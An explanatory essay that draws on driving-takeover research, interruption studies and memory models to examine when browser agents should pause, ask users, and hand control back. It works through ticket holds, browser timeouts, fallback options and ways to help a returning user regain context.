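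The buffer of 6 seconds may be too short. In eight of the ten experiments behind it, the recommended budget was the longest or only one the researchers tried, so a longer one might have worked better. The rule is also slightly circular because drivers take longer to act when they have more time. If the car in the example offers 10 seconds, the driver may use 5 before acting, which leaves a buffer of 5 seconds instead of 6. This effect seems to level off. In an experiment with budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds, mean takeover times were 2.1, 3.0, 3.5 and 3.1 seconds.

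### If the driver does not respond

Part of the danger in Gold and colleagues' experiment was that the car would do nothing more to avoid the accident. A production car can keep driving during the takeover and stop by itself if nobody responds. UN Regulation 157 requires automated lane keeping systems, the motorway systems that fit the description of Level 3, to do both. The regulation came into force in 2021 for speeds up to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h.

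Under the regulation, a takeover request is a "transition demand". For an event known in advance, such as the end of the motorway, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before that point if the driver does nothing. For an unexpected event, it must come as soon as the car detects the problem. The car must make the demand more insistent within four seconds, and it keeps driving in the meantime.

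If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", slowing to a stop in its lane with the hazard lights on. The manoeuvre may not start until ten seconds after the demand, unless the car or the system has a severe fault. The car should normally brake no harder than 4 m/s². From 130 km/h, it would travel about 360 metres during the ten seconds and at least 160 more before stopping.

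If the driver responds by taking hold of the wheel, the regulation also requires the system to confirm that the driver is attentive, for example from the direction of their gaze, before it switches off. But a driver can look at the road without yet understanding what is happening on it.

Kuehn and colleagues set their simulated car to stop if the driver didn't respond to a takeover request within ten seconds. That was too short for a few of the people they tested, and in some cases the car stopped. Stopping makes a missed request less dangerous but not safe, because a car stopped in a motorway lane is at risk from the traffic behind.

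### Silent failures

A car can issue a transition demand only if it detects that the driver needs to take over. In a silent failure, the automation fails without warning. For example, it might misread faded lane markings and drift towards the next lane. The driver has to notice the problem before taking over, and by then most of the available time may be gone.

Few takeover experiments test what happens when the car doesn't ask the driver to take over. Gold and colleagues told participants that the system was flawless, and Kuehn and colleagues used a car that always detected its own limits. In the analysis by Zhang and colleagues, only 34 of the 520 average takeover times came from conditions without a request. Drivers took over faster in those conditions, in 2.40 seconds on average compared with 2.75, but most of these tests used Level 2 systems, where drivers were already supposed to be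 watching. When researchers compared the two conditions directly, drivers were 0.58 seconds faster with a request.

That figure probably understates how much a warning helps a driver who is reading a newspaper, because such a driver might not notice a silent failure at all, and the averages leave out people who never responded.

Evidence from real roads comes mainly from Level 2 cars, where drivers often take over without a request. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 recordings of takeovers by 364 drivers. They excluded takeovers made just before a turn, lane change or stop at a light, and studied 6,206 in which the car continued in its lane. When the driver braked or steered, the first input came before the assistance switched off in 65.6% of cases, so the moment it switched off is a poor guide to when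 the driver decided to act.

Wang and Zhou measured time to collision in 2,031 cases where the car was still closing on the vehicle in front when the assistance switched off. Time to collision is how long the two vehicles would take to collide at their current speeds. In 78.5% of these cases, it reached a lower minimum in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. Among drivers who braked, the average minimum came about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

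The takeover may not have caused this. A gap that is already shrinking usually keeps shrinking until the brakes take effect, whoever is in control. But the result suggests that collision warnings and emergency braking should stay active after the driver takes over, as Kuehn and colleagues also recommend.

### Simulators and real roads

Only 5 of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues combined used a real car. Nobody gets hurt in a simulator, so participants may respond less urgently than they would on a road. But they also know they are in an experiment and that something will probably happen soon. In the 2025 experiment on awareness and spare capacity, the request to take over came 30 to 60 seconds into each automated drive, and in Kuehn and colleagues' study each drive lasted about five minutes.

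Takeover times were shorter in real cars in at least one comparison. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. The drivers were presumably trained testers who were watching the road, so their times are weak evidence of how quickly someone absorbed in a film would take over. Kuehn and colleagues cite other research in which simulator times correlated well with times in real vehicles.

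Zhang and colleagues are more confident in the direction of an effect than in its exact size. For example, using a handheld device probably slows drivers' responses, but the delay on a real motorway may not be 1.33 seconds. They also warn against using their averages to set a safe time budget, because crashes depend on the rare driver who responds extremely late or not at all.

Short experiments also miss what happens to drivers over several hours. In early results from a second study, Kuehn and colleagues found that people with nothing else to do could not stay alert during long automated drives, even when they had slept normally. A ban on phones and tablets would remove the delay from putting one down, but could leave the driver half asleep when the request to take over comes.

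## Which driving findings apply to a paused browser?

A car keeps moving while the driver responds to a takeover request. When a browser agent stops at a payment page, the page usually stays as it is, and the same form may still be there two minutes later. Whether the user understands the page before clicking therefore matters more than how fast they react.

The person's position also differs, since a browser agent's user may be in another building. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) requires the car to issue a takeover request if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second, and the request also switches off any film playing on the car's own screens. People tend to switch to other activities while a browser agent runs, according to *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026). The agent cannot end an activity such as a meeting.

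A car can also slow down after a takeover request, which gives the driver more time before reaching the hazard. An agent can't slow down a website's timer, but it can often choose when the timer starts.

### Clocks that keep running

Some pages have time limits that keep running while the agent is paused. The security firm Fluid Attacks' *Define out of band token lifespan* recommends that login codes sent to a separate device expire after 10 minutes and work only once. If an agent clicks "Send code" while the user is at lunch, the code will probably expire before the user reads it. The user can usually request another, so little is lost.

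Tickets are harder to replace. Moshtix holds them for 10 minutes after the buyer clicks "Buy Tickets" (*Why is there a time limit for checking out*). LA28, the organiser of the 2028 Olympics, allows 30 minutes after the first ticket enters the cart (*Once I add a ticket to my cart*). Ticketmaster's limit varies with demand and appears at the top of every checkout page (*Why is there a time limit for checking out*), so an agent has to read the timer instead of assuming a figure. An auction closes at a set time and can't be restarted, so the agent should find out the most the user is willing to bid well before the end.

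Login sessions usually last longer. NIST, the US standards agency, recommends that sites at the middle of its three security levels ask for a new login after at most one hour of inactivity or 24 hours overall. Sites define inactivity differently. The data company Confluent used to count a user as active if its page was open and visible. Under a change announced for August 2026, it counts mouse, keyboard and window activity instead, and logs idle users out after two hours. An agent that waits with the page open would have counted as active under the old rule but not the new one.

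Remote browsers have their own time limits, because the provider or its customer pays for the computer even while the browser is idle. The table draws on documentation from Browser Use and Cloudflare, on AWS's *StartBrowserSession* and Browserbase's *Timeout*, and on Ryu's *Why we built inactivity timeouts*, a post about the provider Steel.

| Provider | When the remote browser closes |
|---|---|
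| Browser Use, June 2026 | After 15 minutes of inactivity, and after four hours at most |
| Browser Use, late November 2026 | About 2 minutes after the agent's run ends, or 15 minutes if the developer sets `keepAlive` to 900 seconds |
| Cloudflare | After 60 seconds of inactivity, unless the developer extends this |
| Steel | After 5 minutes by default and up to 24 hours on the largest plan; developers can add a shorter inactivity limit |
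| AWS | After one hour by default and eight hours at most, even if someone is using it |
| Browserbase | At the limit the developer sets, six hours at most |

An inactivity limit can cut off a user who is reading carefully. In Steel's system, clicks and typing in the live view restart the inactivity clock, but reading doesn't, because it sends nothing to the browser. Ryu gives sample code with a one-minute inactivity limit. With that setting, someone who spent 90 seconds studying a cancellation policy could lose the page before acting.

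### A ticket hold that runs out

Suppose an agent puts two Olympic tickets in the cart at 12:00, and the site holds them until 12:30. The agent fills in names and contact details, reaches the payment page at 12:06 and asks the user to take over. The user sees the message at 12:26 and needs eight minutes to check the order and enter a card number. The site releases the tickets four minutes before the user finishes.

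To find the latest safe moment for the request, let *H* be the length of the hold, *R* the time until the user responds, *C* the time the user needs to check and complete the page, and *P* a margin for processing the payment. Counting from the start of the hold, the agent must send the request by

*t* = *H* − *R* − *C* − *P*.

With a one-minute margin, *t* is 30 − 20 − 8 − 1 = 1, so the agent should have asked at 12:01. It could have filled in the form while it waited, much as an automated car keeps driving after a takeover request. Following OpenAI's advice to finish the safe work first would have lost the tickets, because adding an item to a cart on a ticket site starts a countdown, even though it looks like safe work.

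The 20 and 8 minutes come from Skiddle's *How long will I get to buy after I'm notified*. This ticket seller gives people on its waiting list 20 minutes to respond to an alert that a ticket is available, then 8 minutes to pay. These limits don't measure how long people take, but SimpleTix's *Unblock seats and remove tickets on hold* advises event organisers against cart timers shorter than 8 minutes because complaints increase below that.

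For a 10-minute hold like Moshtix's, *t* is 10 − 20 − 8 − 1 = −19, so the agent would have to ask 19 minutes before it reserved the tickets. It should therefore find suitable seats, ask whether the user is free to pay, and click "Buy Tickets" only after they answer. Skiddle's procedure works like this, since the eight minutes for payment start only once the person has responded. But the seats may sell while the agent waits for an answer.

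A confirmation would leave more time than a takeover. If the user only had to approve the order and this took two minutes, *t* would rise from 1 to 7, and the request at 12:06 would have been early enough.

The choice of *R* matters most. Suppose half of this user's replies arrive within 5 minutes, but one in ten takes more than 20. An agent that allowed 5 minutes for a reply would ask at 12:16 and lose the tickets about half the time, while one that allowed 20 minutes would lose them about one time in ten.

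The calculation also assumes that the ticket hold expires first. On Browser Use's default setting in late November 2026, the remote browser would close at about 12:08, two minutes after the agent stopped to ask. The next run would start in a fresh browser without the user's page. A saved profile can carry cookies and other stored data over to a new session, according to Browser Use's *Create Session*, so the user might still be logged in, but whether the tickets were still in the cart would depend on the site. In June, Browser Use suggested sending the agent a trivial task such as "wait" to reset the inactivity timer, which keeps the browser open but does not extend the ticket hold.

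### If nobody answers

An automated car's main fallback is to stop, and newer rules keep this principle. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that in June a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. According to the car-security company AutoCrypt's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a car that relies on a person as its backup must verify that the person is ready before handing over control, and must bring itself to a safe state if they don't respond.

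An agent has several fallbacks, and the best one depends on the task.

| Fallback | What it preserves | What the user may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | The agent's place in the task | The seats, the login or the browser, if one expires |
| Saving a draft | Text and choices already entered | The price or the reservation |
| Cancelling | Nothing, but it leaves no loose ends | The offer and the work of finding it |
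| Returning the page unfinished | The work, if the page is still open | Time spent working out what remains to be done |

Developers have made it easy for agents to wait for a person. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, saves the agent's state, pauses for a person's decision and continues hours or days later. *SemaClaw* (2026) presents a system that stores the pending action, its details and the reason for it, so an approval can arrive after any delay. Neither method preserves the website, so the button the agent planned to click may no longer exist when it resumes.

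An agent can at least notice when an offer expires. *SentinelBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that monitor websites, includes a waiting tool that takes a condition and a maximum time. The tool reloads the page at growing intervals and makes a final check when the time runs out. During a 30-minute wait, it would reload after about 3, 9, 17 and 25 minutes. This works for a page that shows whether tickets are available, but reloading a checkout page might erase what the agent has typed.

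A draft suits an email or a job application, where the text is most of the work and nobody else can take it. Cancelling suits a reservation that will cost money if the user doesn't turn up, but it can have other consequences, such as losing a place in a queue, so the agent should have permission in advance. In July 2026, OpenAI designed its cloud browser to return the page unfinished at any step it didn't support.

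For the Olympic tickets, a sensible fallback would be for the agent to wait until shortly before 12:30, record the seats and price in the chat, and let the hold lapse. LA28 starts a new 30-minute hold if the buyer adds a ticket again, so the agent could try once more when the user returns. Renewing the hold all afternoon would defeat the purpose of the time limit, which Moshtix and Ticketmaster both say is to make tickets available to as many people as possible.

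Two rules for automated cars would also suit agents. A car has to allow time for its automatic stop before the motorway ends, and an agent that needs a minute to save a draft has to start a minute before the browser closes. Under the United Nations regulation, the car can't drive off again after that stop without input from the driver. Similarly, an agent whose hold on seats has expired should not treat a late "yes" as permission to buy whatever seats are left.

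### Stopping halfway through a change

Stopping isn't always the cautious choice. Suppose a traveller asks an agent to move a hotel stay from Friday to Saturday. The agent cancels Friday's room, then finds it needs the user's approval to pay for Saturday's, and pauses. If the user doesn't answer, they have no room. The agent could book Friday again, but the room may be gone or cost more, and the agent doesn't have permission to pay for Saturday.

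Databases avoid this problem with transactions, in which either all the changes take effect or none do. Two hotels' websites don't share transactions, so the agent has to choose a safer order. It can get approval for the whole exchange before it cancels anything. It can also book Saturday first and then cancel Friday. A pause between those steps leaves the traveller with two rooms, which is a nuisance but easy to fix while Friday can still be cancelled for free.

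A similar problem arises when a car changes lanes. Under the United Nations regulation, a car should not start a lane change if a takeover request is known to be due before the change ends, because the driver might have to take over between lanes. The regulation also lets the car delay handing over control during an emergency manoeuvre until the risk of collision has passed.

An agent could follow the same two rules. Before starting a change, it should look ahead for steps that need the user. If a single approved click would complete the change, it should usually make that click before pausing. The second rule is less suitable when the user presses stop, since they may have noticed that the change itself is wrong. In the hotel example, if Friday's room is already cancelled and the traveller doesn't know it, aborting at once is the worst of the options that Feng and colleagues list for an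 interrupted agent.

### What carries over from driving

The specific times from driving studies do not apply to a paused browser. Drivers' takeover times include moving their hands and feet to the controls, and the experiments' time budgets depended on how soon the car would crash. Steering angle and peak acceleration also have no counterpart in a browser. A comparable study of agents would count wrong clicks and missed errors, and measure how long people looked at the page before their first irreversible action.

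The rule Liang and colleagues propose, a predicted takeover time plus a buffer, does apply to a paused browser, and the ticket calculation is a version of it. But the takeover time would be harder to predict. They consider sensors in the steering wheel and pedals a well-validated basis for predicting a driver's response, while a browser agent might have data only on whether the app is open and how long the user took to reply before.

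Of the broader findings, the danger of silent failure has the best support from research on agents. In Peng and colleagues' field study, users almost never noticed the choices an agent had made for them. A missing confirmation can also mislead users after a task has succeeded. In July 2026, OpenAI warned that the last screenshot of a completed task could appear blank, and told users to check the result before retrying. Someone who didn't check might order the same thing twice.

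There is partial evidence that people's responses vary widely. Guo and colleagues found large differences in how often and how late users stepped in, but they did not measure how long users took to answer a request from the agent. We can fairly safely infer that these times vary even more than drivers' do, because a driver is already in the car, while a browser user may be away from the computer.

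In driving, a person's first action doesn't prove that they understand the situation. Applying this finding to agents is also an inference. A driver's first action may not be deliberate. In *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026), one driver describes flinching, grabbing the wheel and getting control without wanting it, and another says that barely tapping the brake is enough. Because the first seconds after a takeover are risky, *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) focuses on them, using recordings of 41 people. In a browser, the risk comes with the first click that has consequences, however long the user waits to make it. A stray tap on a live payment page could buy the tickets. A separate "Take over task" button, like Chrome's, makes it clearer that the user meant to take control, but not that they have read the page.

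Practice probably helps users too, but this is the least certain of the four findings. Drivers were faster at their second takeover, but it took place in the same simulator and often in a similar situation. A user who has taken over before will know where to find the buttons for taking and returning control, but the next handoff may be on an unfamiliar website. Practice could also do harm if users learn to approve requests without reading them. Guo and colleagues compared new and returning users' ratings but not their mistakes, so their comparison can't show whether practice helps.

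## When should the request reach the user?

An agent often needs its user while the user is busy with something else. *LHAW* (2026), a set of long tasks with details missing, lists three drawbacks of asking: a question interrupts the user, holds up the work until the reply comes, and reduces trust if the agent asks too much. A well-timed request can lessen the interruption and the delay, but the moment that suits the user best may be a bad time to pause the task.

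### What an interruption does to other work

Adamczyk and Bailey tested whether the timing of an interruption matters in *If Not Now, When?* (2004). They first had 25 people watch recordings of computer tasks and note where one step ended and the next began. They predicted that an interruption would do the least harm at a boundary most viewers agreed on, and the most harm in the middle of a step.

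Sixteen other people then edited documents, summarised short videos and searched the web for publications. In most runs, a news story suddenly filled the screen, and the participant had to choose a headline for it before continuing. During editing, for example, the story appeared just after a correction (a "best" moment), halfway through one (a "worst" moment) or at a random moment.

Participants rated their annoyance 56% higher at the worst moments than at the best, and their frustration 49% higher. The timing had no measurable effect on how long the tasks took or how quickly people returned to them, though the log recorded times only to the nearest second. Annoyance was 43% higher at random moments than at the best ones, and frustration was 20% higher. But with only 16 people, random and best moments differed significantly only in how much time pressure people felt. The evidence is therefore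 stronger for avoiding bad moments than for searching for ideal ones.

Bailey and Konstan (2006) compared interruptions during tasks with interruptions between them, across six kinds of task, including adding, counting and reading. Hamid, Li and Liang (2026) summarise the result in *When 2Talk*, writing that interrupting people during a task can make them slower, less accurate, more annoyed and more anxious.

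People had to return to their tasks in these experiments, but Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, studied what people do when returning is up to them. They logged the computer activity of 27 people at one company for two weeks and recorded how the participants responded to email and instant-message alerts.

| | Email | Instant message |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that people switched to within 15 seconds | 41% | 71% |
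| Average time before they went back to any program they had left | 9 min 33 s | 8 min |
| Further time before they resumed their work, after an immediate switch | 16 min 33 s | 10 min 58 s |

People who responded to an email alert immediately were away from their work for about 26 minutes on average. A minority of very long absences raises this average. After 27% of alerts, people took more than two hours to resume work in the window they had been using before the alert.

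The alerts may not have caused all of this delay, since people also switch tasks unprompted and the study had no comparison group without alerts. But people clearly spent much of the time on things other than the reply. After switching, they opened and wrote emails at about seven times their usual rate. Approving an agent's request may take ten seconds, but if the request arrives by email, the user may start answering other messages too. A notification that includes the question and the possible answers would probably be less disruptive.

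Interruptions can also do harm that doesn't show up in the work. Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, had 48 people, mostly German students, play a personnel manager with 12 emails to answer. In two of the three rounds, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged them with a question roughly every two minutes. Not counting the time spent on these questions, participants finished in about 20.5 minutes when interrupted and 22.8 minutes when left alone. When interrupted, they wrote slightly shorter emails that were just as polite and had no more errors. But their stress ratings rose from 6.9 to more than 9 on a 20-point scale, and their ratings of frustration and effort rose too.

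Mark and colleagues suggest that people worked faster to make up for the time they expected to lose. Questions about personnel matters were no less disruptive than questions about the company party, so an agent shouldn't treat a question as harmless just because it relates to the user's current task. *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time* (2010), a working paper that Robert Marsh co-wrote, reports the opposite pattern, with slower work and no effect on stress. The effect on speed is therefore uncertain, and a developer who wants to know whether an agent interrupts too much should measure both speed and strain.

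### Waits of about a minute

Users may also be idle when the agent needs them, or may have left only because it was slow. Pu and colleagues interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who used agents every day, mostly for work such as coding, research and making images. The participants found it hard to predict how long a run would take. One said it could finish "within five seconds, or like an hour." Ten often watched the agent for mistakes, which felt like wasted time, and eleven switched to other work. Seven also mentioned their phones or social media.

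People who switched to another task still had to monitor the agent, because it might finish, get stuck or need an answer at any moment. One participant in a later test described "constantly checking" on it. In an ordinary interruption, a person leaves one task to attend to another, but someone using an agent has to keep track of both.

Pu and colleagues then built Sidecar, a panel next to the agent's chat. It lists choices the agent made without instructions, suggests ideas, and answers questions about the run. It can't change the agent's work, and its suggestions reach the agent only if the user sends them. Sixteen people made short videos or simple web programs, once with Sidecar and once without. The median wait was a little over a minute in both conditions.

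| | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Share of waiting time spent in other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Waits in which the user left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| How scattered their attention felt (median, 1–7) | 6 | 3 |
| Mental demand (median, 1–7) | 2.5 | 5 |

Six participants used the panel to spot unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. This supports showing pending decisions alongside the agent's work without interrupting the user, so that a user who is watching can make one before the agent has to stop. Participants didn't want pop-ups, and they found it tiring when suggestions came too fast or concerned steps too far ahead.

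The panel suits someone who wants to stay involved in creative work. A person who has asked an agent to renew their parking permit probably wants to do something else in the meantime, which they can't do if they have to stay on the page. The study compared Sidecar with no panel at all in a single session, so its results don't show which feature helped or whether people would still use Sidecar after a month.

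It would help if an agent could tell the user, "I'll need you in about three minutes." Pu and colleagues tried using a language model to predict the length of each wait, but its predictions were too inaccurate to use and tended to be too long. A user who checks email during a one-minute wait may well be gone for ten minutes, so the agent can't count on them being back when it stops.

### Speaking now, later or not at all

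Hamid and colleagues tested selective timing with 41 people who rode as passengers in a simulated self-driving car. In one version, a voice announced every event immediately. The other followed a plan the researchers fixed in advance. It announced an emergency vehicle immediately and waited 20 seconds before mentioning a blocked drop-off point or a later arrival time. It did not mention a pedestrian crossing, roadworks or a slight slowdown.

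| Average rating (1–7) | Every event at once | Selective |
|---|---|---|
| Interruption | 3.71 | 2.14 |
| Appropriateness | 4.50 | 5.09 |
| Usefulness | 4.51 | 3.71 |
| Trust in the decision to speak or not | 4.95 | 4.96 |

The loss in usefulness came from leaving messages out. When the car gave no message about the pedestrian, the usefulness rating fell from 4.71 to 2.39, whereas delayed messages seemed about as useful as immediate ones. Passengers who had little trust in automated cars beforehand were less keen on the selective version. For some, a message was proof that the car had detected something, and one said that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event."

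These results apply fairly directly to an agent's progress reports, such as a note that it has filled in a form. They apply less to questions and approvals. The passengers had nothing to decide, and the car kept driving whether or not it spoke, so a late message could not delay the trip. An agent that withholds a question has to choose for the user or leave the task unfinished. Silence is also riskier in software because a passenger can see the pedestrian, while the user of a remote browser may see nothing. A delay of 20 seconds is also short compared with waiting until someone finishes writing a report.

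### How long an answer stays useful

The agent may not be able to wait for a convenient moment to ask. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly an answer loses its value. They used 84 tasks that each lacked a detail, and supplied that detail at fixed points in the run, whether or not the agent would have asked. The tasks covered software tool use, office work on a simulated company platform, and code repair.

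The table gives results for the software tools. "Goal" means the agent didn't know what the user wanted it to produce, and "input" means it didn't know which data to use. Each figure is the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| When the detail arrived | Goal | Input |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
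| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that answers about goals lose nearly all their value after the first tenth of the run, while answers about inputs stay useful until about halfway. The contrast looks weaker in their figures, where both kinds of answer had lost about three-quarters of their 10% benefit by the 30% point. Some of the averages also come from very few cases. Still, the results favour asking early for both kinds of answer. A very late answer about inputs seems to have been worse than none, perhaps because too little of the run was left to use it properly.

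Late answers were more useful when the missing detail was a rule or a limit. In the code repairs, the success rate was 0.68 when the agent learned the rule 90% of the way through and 0.56 when it never did. This contradicts the paper's broader claim that any answer after the midpoint is worse than not asking.

The models that Gulati and colleagues tested on 100 office tasks each did not ask the user questions early. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 tasks, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, first asking 50% of the way through on average. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models may do better, but even a model that asks at the right point can get the answer too late, because the user needs time to reply.

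### Four policies and three questions

An agent can ask everything before it starts, ask each question as soon as it comes up, hold questions until the user takes a break, or collect several into one request. Suppose that at 10:00 someone asks an agent to arrange a trip to a conference and then goes back to writing a report. Their next break is at 10:40. Three questions come up:

- At 10:05, the agent finds two suitable hotels. Either will do until the evening, when free cancellation ends. The agent could also have asked about hotels at 10:00.
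- At 10:10, it finds a flight for £50 less than usual. The airline will hold the price until 10:25, and the user has to approve the purchase.
- At 10:15, it reaches the conference's registration form, which offers two workshops. Registration closes at noon.

In this example, an interruption during the writing is as bad for the user as losing £6, and one during the break is as bad as losing £1. A question at 10:00 doesn't interrupt the user, who is still talking to the agent. The user has a 5% chance of missing the fare with 15 minutes to respond and a 20% chance with 10 minutes. The wrong workshop would be as bad as losing £20.

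| Policy | What happens | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ask everything before starting | The user settles the hotel. The agent doesn't yet know about the fare or the workshops, so it loses the fare and guesses the workshop | £50 + £10 = £60 |
| Ask at once | The agent interrupts the user three times | £18 + £2.50 = £20.50 |
| Hold until a break | The user answers everything at 10:40, after the fare has gone | £1 + £50 = £51 |
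| Collect into one request | The agent sends all three questions at 10:15 | £6 + £10 = £16 |

Collecting the questions is the best single policy because it interrupts the user once instead of three times and still leaves time to save the fare. But waiting for the workshop question raises the expected loss on the flight from £2.50 to £10. A mixture of policies does better. The agent sends the flight request at 10:10, includes the hotel question because it is interrupting the user anyway, and holds the workshop question until 10:40. This costs £6 + £2.50 + £1 = £9.50.

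If the fare had no deadline, the agent could hold all three questions until 10:40 at a cost of £1. Asking at the start would also work much better if the agent asked for a spending limit. At 10:00, the user could approve any direct flight under a certain price and choose the type of hotel, leaving only the workshop question, which could wait for the break. However, the user would not get to check the flight before the agent bought it.

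The user may overlook the urgent item in a combined request, a drawback these figures don't reflect. The flight should therefore come first, with its deadline.

### Several agents and one user

Someone who runs several agents at once may have questions waiting from all of them. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this situation mathematically. Each agent lacks one detail, which it can look for in old records or request from the user. It can also continue any work that doesn't depend on that detail.

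Wang and colleagues prove that it can be best for an agent with plenty of other work to ask its question without delay, because it can use the time it spends waiting for the reply. An agent with nothing else to do may be better off searching the records first. In one of their examples, the chance that the user has to answer rises from 50% to 75% when the agent has one extra piece of work. The agent can also keep searching while the user is unavailable and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. A low number of questions is therefore not a reliable sign of a well-designed agent.

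They also prove that no fixed priority score can always put the questions in the best order, because the best order depends on what else is waiting. Suppose question A is urgent, but its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer itself. Question B is less urgent, and its agent has only a 10% chance. If these are the only two questions, the user should answer A first. If question C, which only the user can answer, is also waiting, the user should start with B, because A's agent will probably find its own answer while the user is answering B, and the user can then go straight to C.

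Wang and colleagues' method estimates how much any two tasks would delay each other. In simulations, it reduced total costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three common rules for when to ask. But the model treats interruptions as equally disruptive whatever the user is doing and assumes the user answers questions one at a time, so it can't show when to wait for a break or whether to combine questions.

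### When the user's break comes too late

The best time to send a request depends on both the user's other work and what the agent is about to do. For example, the agent may need to know whether the user wants a refundable ticket before it searches for flights. No price is on hold yet, so waiting ten minutes for a break in the user's work usually does little harm, and the agent can look at hotels in the meantime. If it guesses instead, it may have to repeat the search. Once it has found a fare that is about to expire, each minute of waiting makes the user more likely to lose it.

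The agent should wait for a break if

(added chance of missing the deadline) × (loss from missing it) < (cost of interrupting now) − (cost of interrupting at the break).

In the conference example, waiting for a break saves £5 and the fare is worth £50, so waiting makes sense only if it adds less than 10 percentage points to the chance of losing the fare. With £500 at stake, the limit would be one percentage point. For the hotel, waiting adds practically no risk until the evening.

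The agent also has to detect when the user is taking a break. In Adamczyk and Bailey's experiment, a researcher watched each participant's screen and sent the interruptions by hand. A browser agent usually has access only to its own browser, so it would also need access to the user's other programs or calendar. Many people would reasonably refuse to give it.

Letting users choose the moment is simpler. In Iqbal and Horvitz's study, people put off responding to 59% of email alerts, waiting seven and a half minutes on average before switching to email. They also finished paragraphs at a higher rate before switching, which suggests they were looking for a good place to stop. An agent could therefore leave the hotel question in the chat without an alert, but play a sound for the fare and put the deadline in the notification. Visible alerts for minor questions would be harder to ignore, since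 people switched to the other 41% of emails within 15 seconds.

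## How can a returning user regain context quickly?

Suppose the traveller who wanted a train from Leeds to London approves the payment, goes back to writing a report, and 20 minutes later gets a request to take over. The browser shows an error on a page they have never seen, in a form the agent filled in. The page shows only the latest state, not the trains the agent rejected or anything it did elsewhere. The traveller may also have forgotten part of what they asked for, such as the price limit.

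### How a suspended goal fades

Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, treat a goal as an ordinary memory that competes with other memories. The most active goal directs what a person does next. They calculate a goal's activation as

*m* = ln(*n* / √*T*),

where *n* is how often the person has brought the goal to mind and *T* is its age in seconds. In the model, someone concentrating on a goal can bring it to mind about ten times a second.

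If the traveller thinks about the booking for two seconds, *n* is 20 and *m* is 2.65. If they then think only about the report, *m* falls to zero after 400 seconds and to −0.55 after 20 minutes. In the model, a memory cannot be retrieved once *m* is below zero. A plan to rewrite a sentence, formed ten seconds ago with one second of thought, has an *m* of 1.15. These figures only illustrate the pattern, because Altmann and Trafton tested the model on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people set a new goal about every seven seconds. Experiments with a similar puzzle are consistent with this pattern. Hodgetts and Jones (2006) found that people took longer to retrieve a goal when they had left it for longer or when the interruption was more complex.

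A reminder can make an old goal active again, but in this model the person has to notice the reminder both before leaving the task and on return. Otherwise they have no link between the reminder and the goal. Experiments in *Contextual cues aid recovery from interruption* support this. People resumed faster if they had a moment to take in visual cues before the interruption, and they found it harder to resume if those cues changed during the break.

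The traveller can't use the payment page as a reminder of the task, because the page didn't exist when they described it. An agent should remind them by repeating their own request, "Friday morning for under £80", instead of translating it into station codes and ticket types.

The same account applies to the report the traveller has to leave. Altmann and Trafton point out that a ringing phone gives people a few seconds to note where they are in their work before answering. A notification gives the traveller the same chance, which they lose if a payment page suddenly covers the report.

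### Cues that people notice

A reminder also has to be obvious. In *Huh, what was I doing?*, Trafton, Altmann and Brock (2005) had 44 students equip and send out tanks in a computer task, and interrupted them ten times per 20-minute session for about 30 seconds each time. On return, one group saw a red arrow pointing to the last thing they had clicked, another found the cursor where they had left it, and a third got no cue. The arrow helped students resume faster, but the cursor was no better than having no cue.

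A cursor resting on the right field is probably not enough to help a user regain context when taking over a browser. Trafton and colleagues note that earlier experiments found no benefit even from a visible marker, perhaps because those experiments measured the time for the whole task instead of the first few seconds after people returned to the task.

The arrow may also do less for an agent's user, who didn't make the last click. It would show them where to look, but not why. The same applies to screenshots. *Using Visual Histories to Reconstruct the Mental Context of Suspended Activities* (Rule, Tabard and Hollan) found that small pictures of people's own desktops helped them recall their earlier work in detail. A picture of a page that only the agent visited can inform the user, but it can't help them recall work they didn't do.

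### Learning what changed

The agent keeps working while the user is away, so the user also needs to find out what has changed. An experiment on naval monitoring suggests that replaying the missed steps can be worse than giving no help.

In *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (St. John, Smallman and Manes, 2005), 35 people watched about 50 aircraft on a map and had to report important changes, such as an unknown aircraft coming within 50 miles. The screen went blank several times for 30 seconds or two minutes while the aircraft kept moving. Each participant had one of four aids or none.

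| Aid | Result |
|---|---|
| Replay of the missed period at 20 times normal speed | Slower than no aid |
| The same replay, with markers on aircraft that had changed | Fewer missed changes than with no aid |
| Markers without a replay | Few missed changes, but the most wrong reports |
| A table listing each change | 57% faster than no aid, with no missed changes |

After an interruption, people with the plain replay took 32 seconds to report each change they had missed, compared with 10 seconds for those with the table. The replay group still used it about 30 times in each 15-minute scenario, so how often people used it was a poor measure of how much it helped. The markers showed which aircraft had changed but not how. A browser agent that only highlights "updated" fields would likewise leave users guessing what had changed in them.

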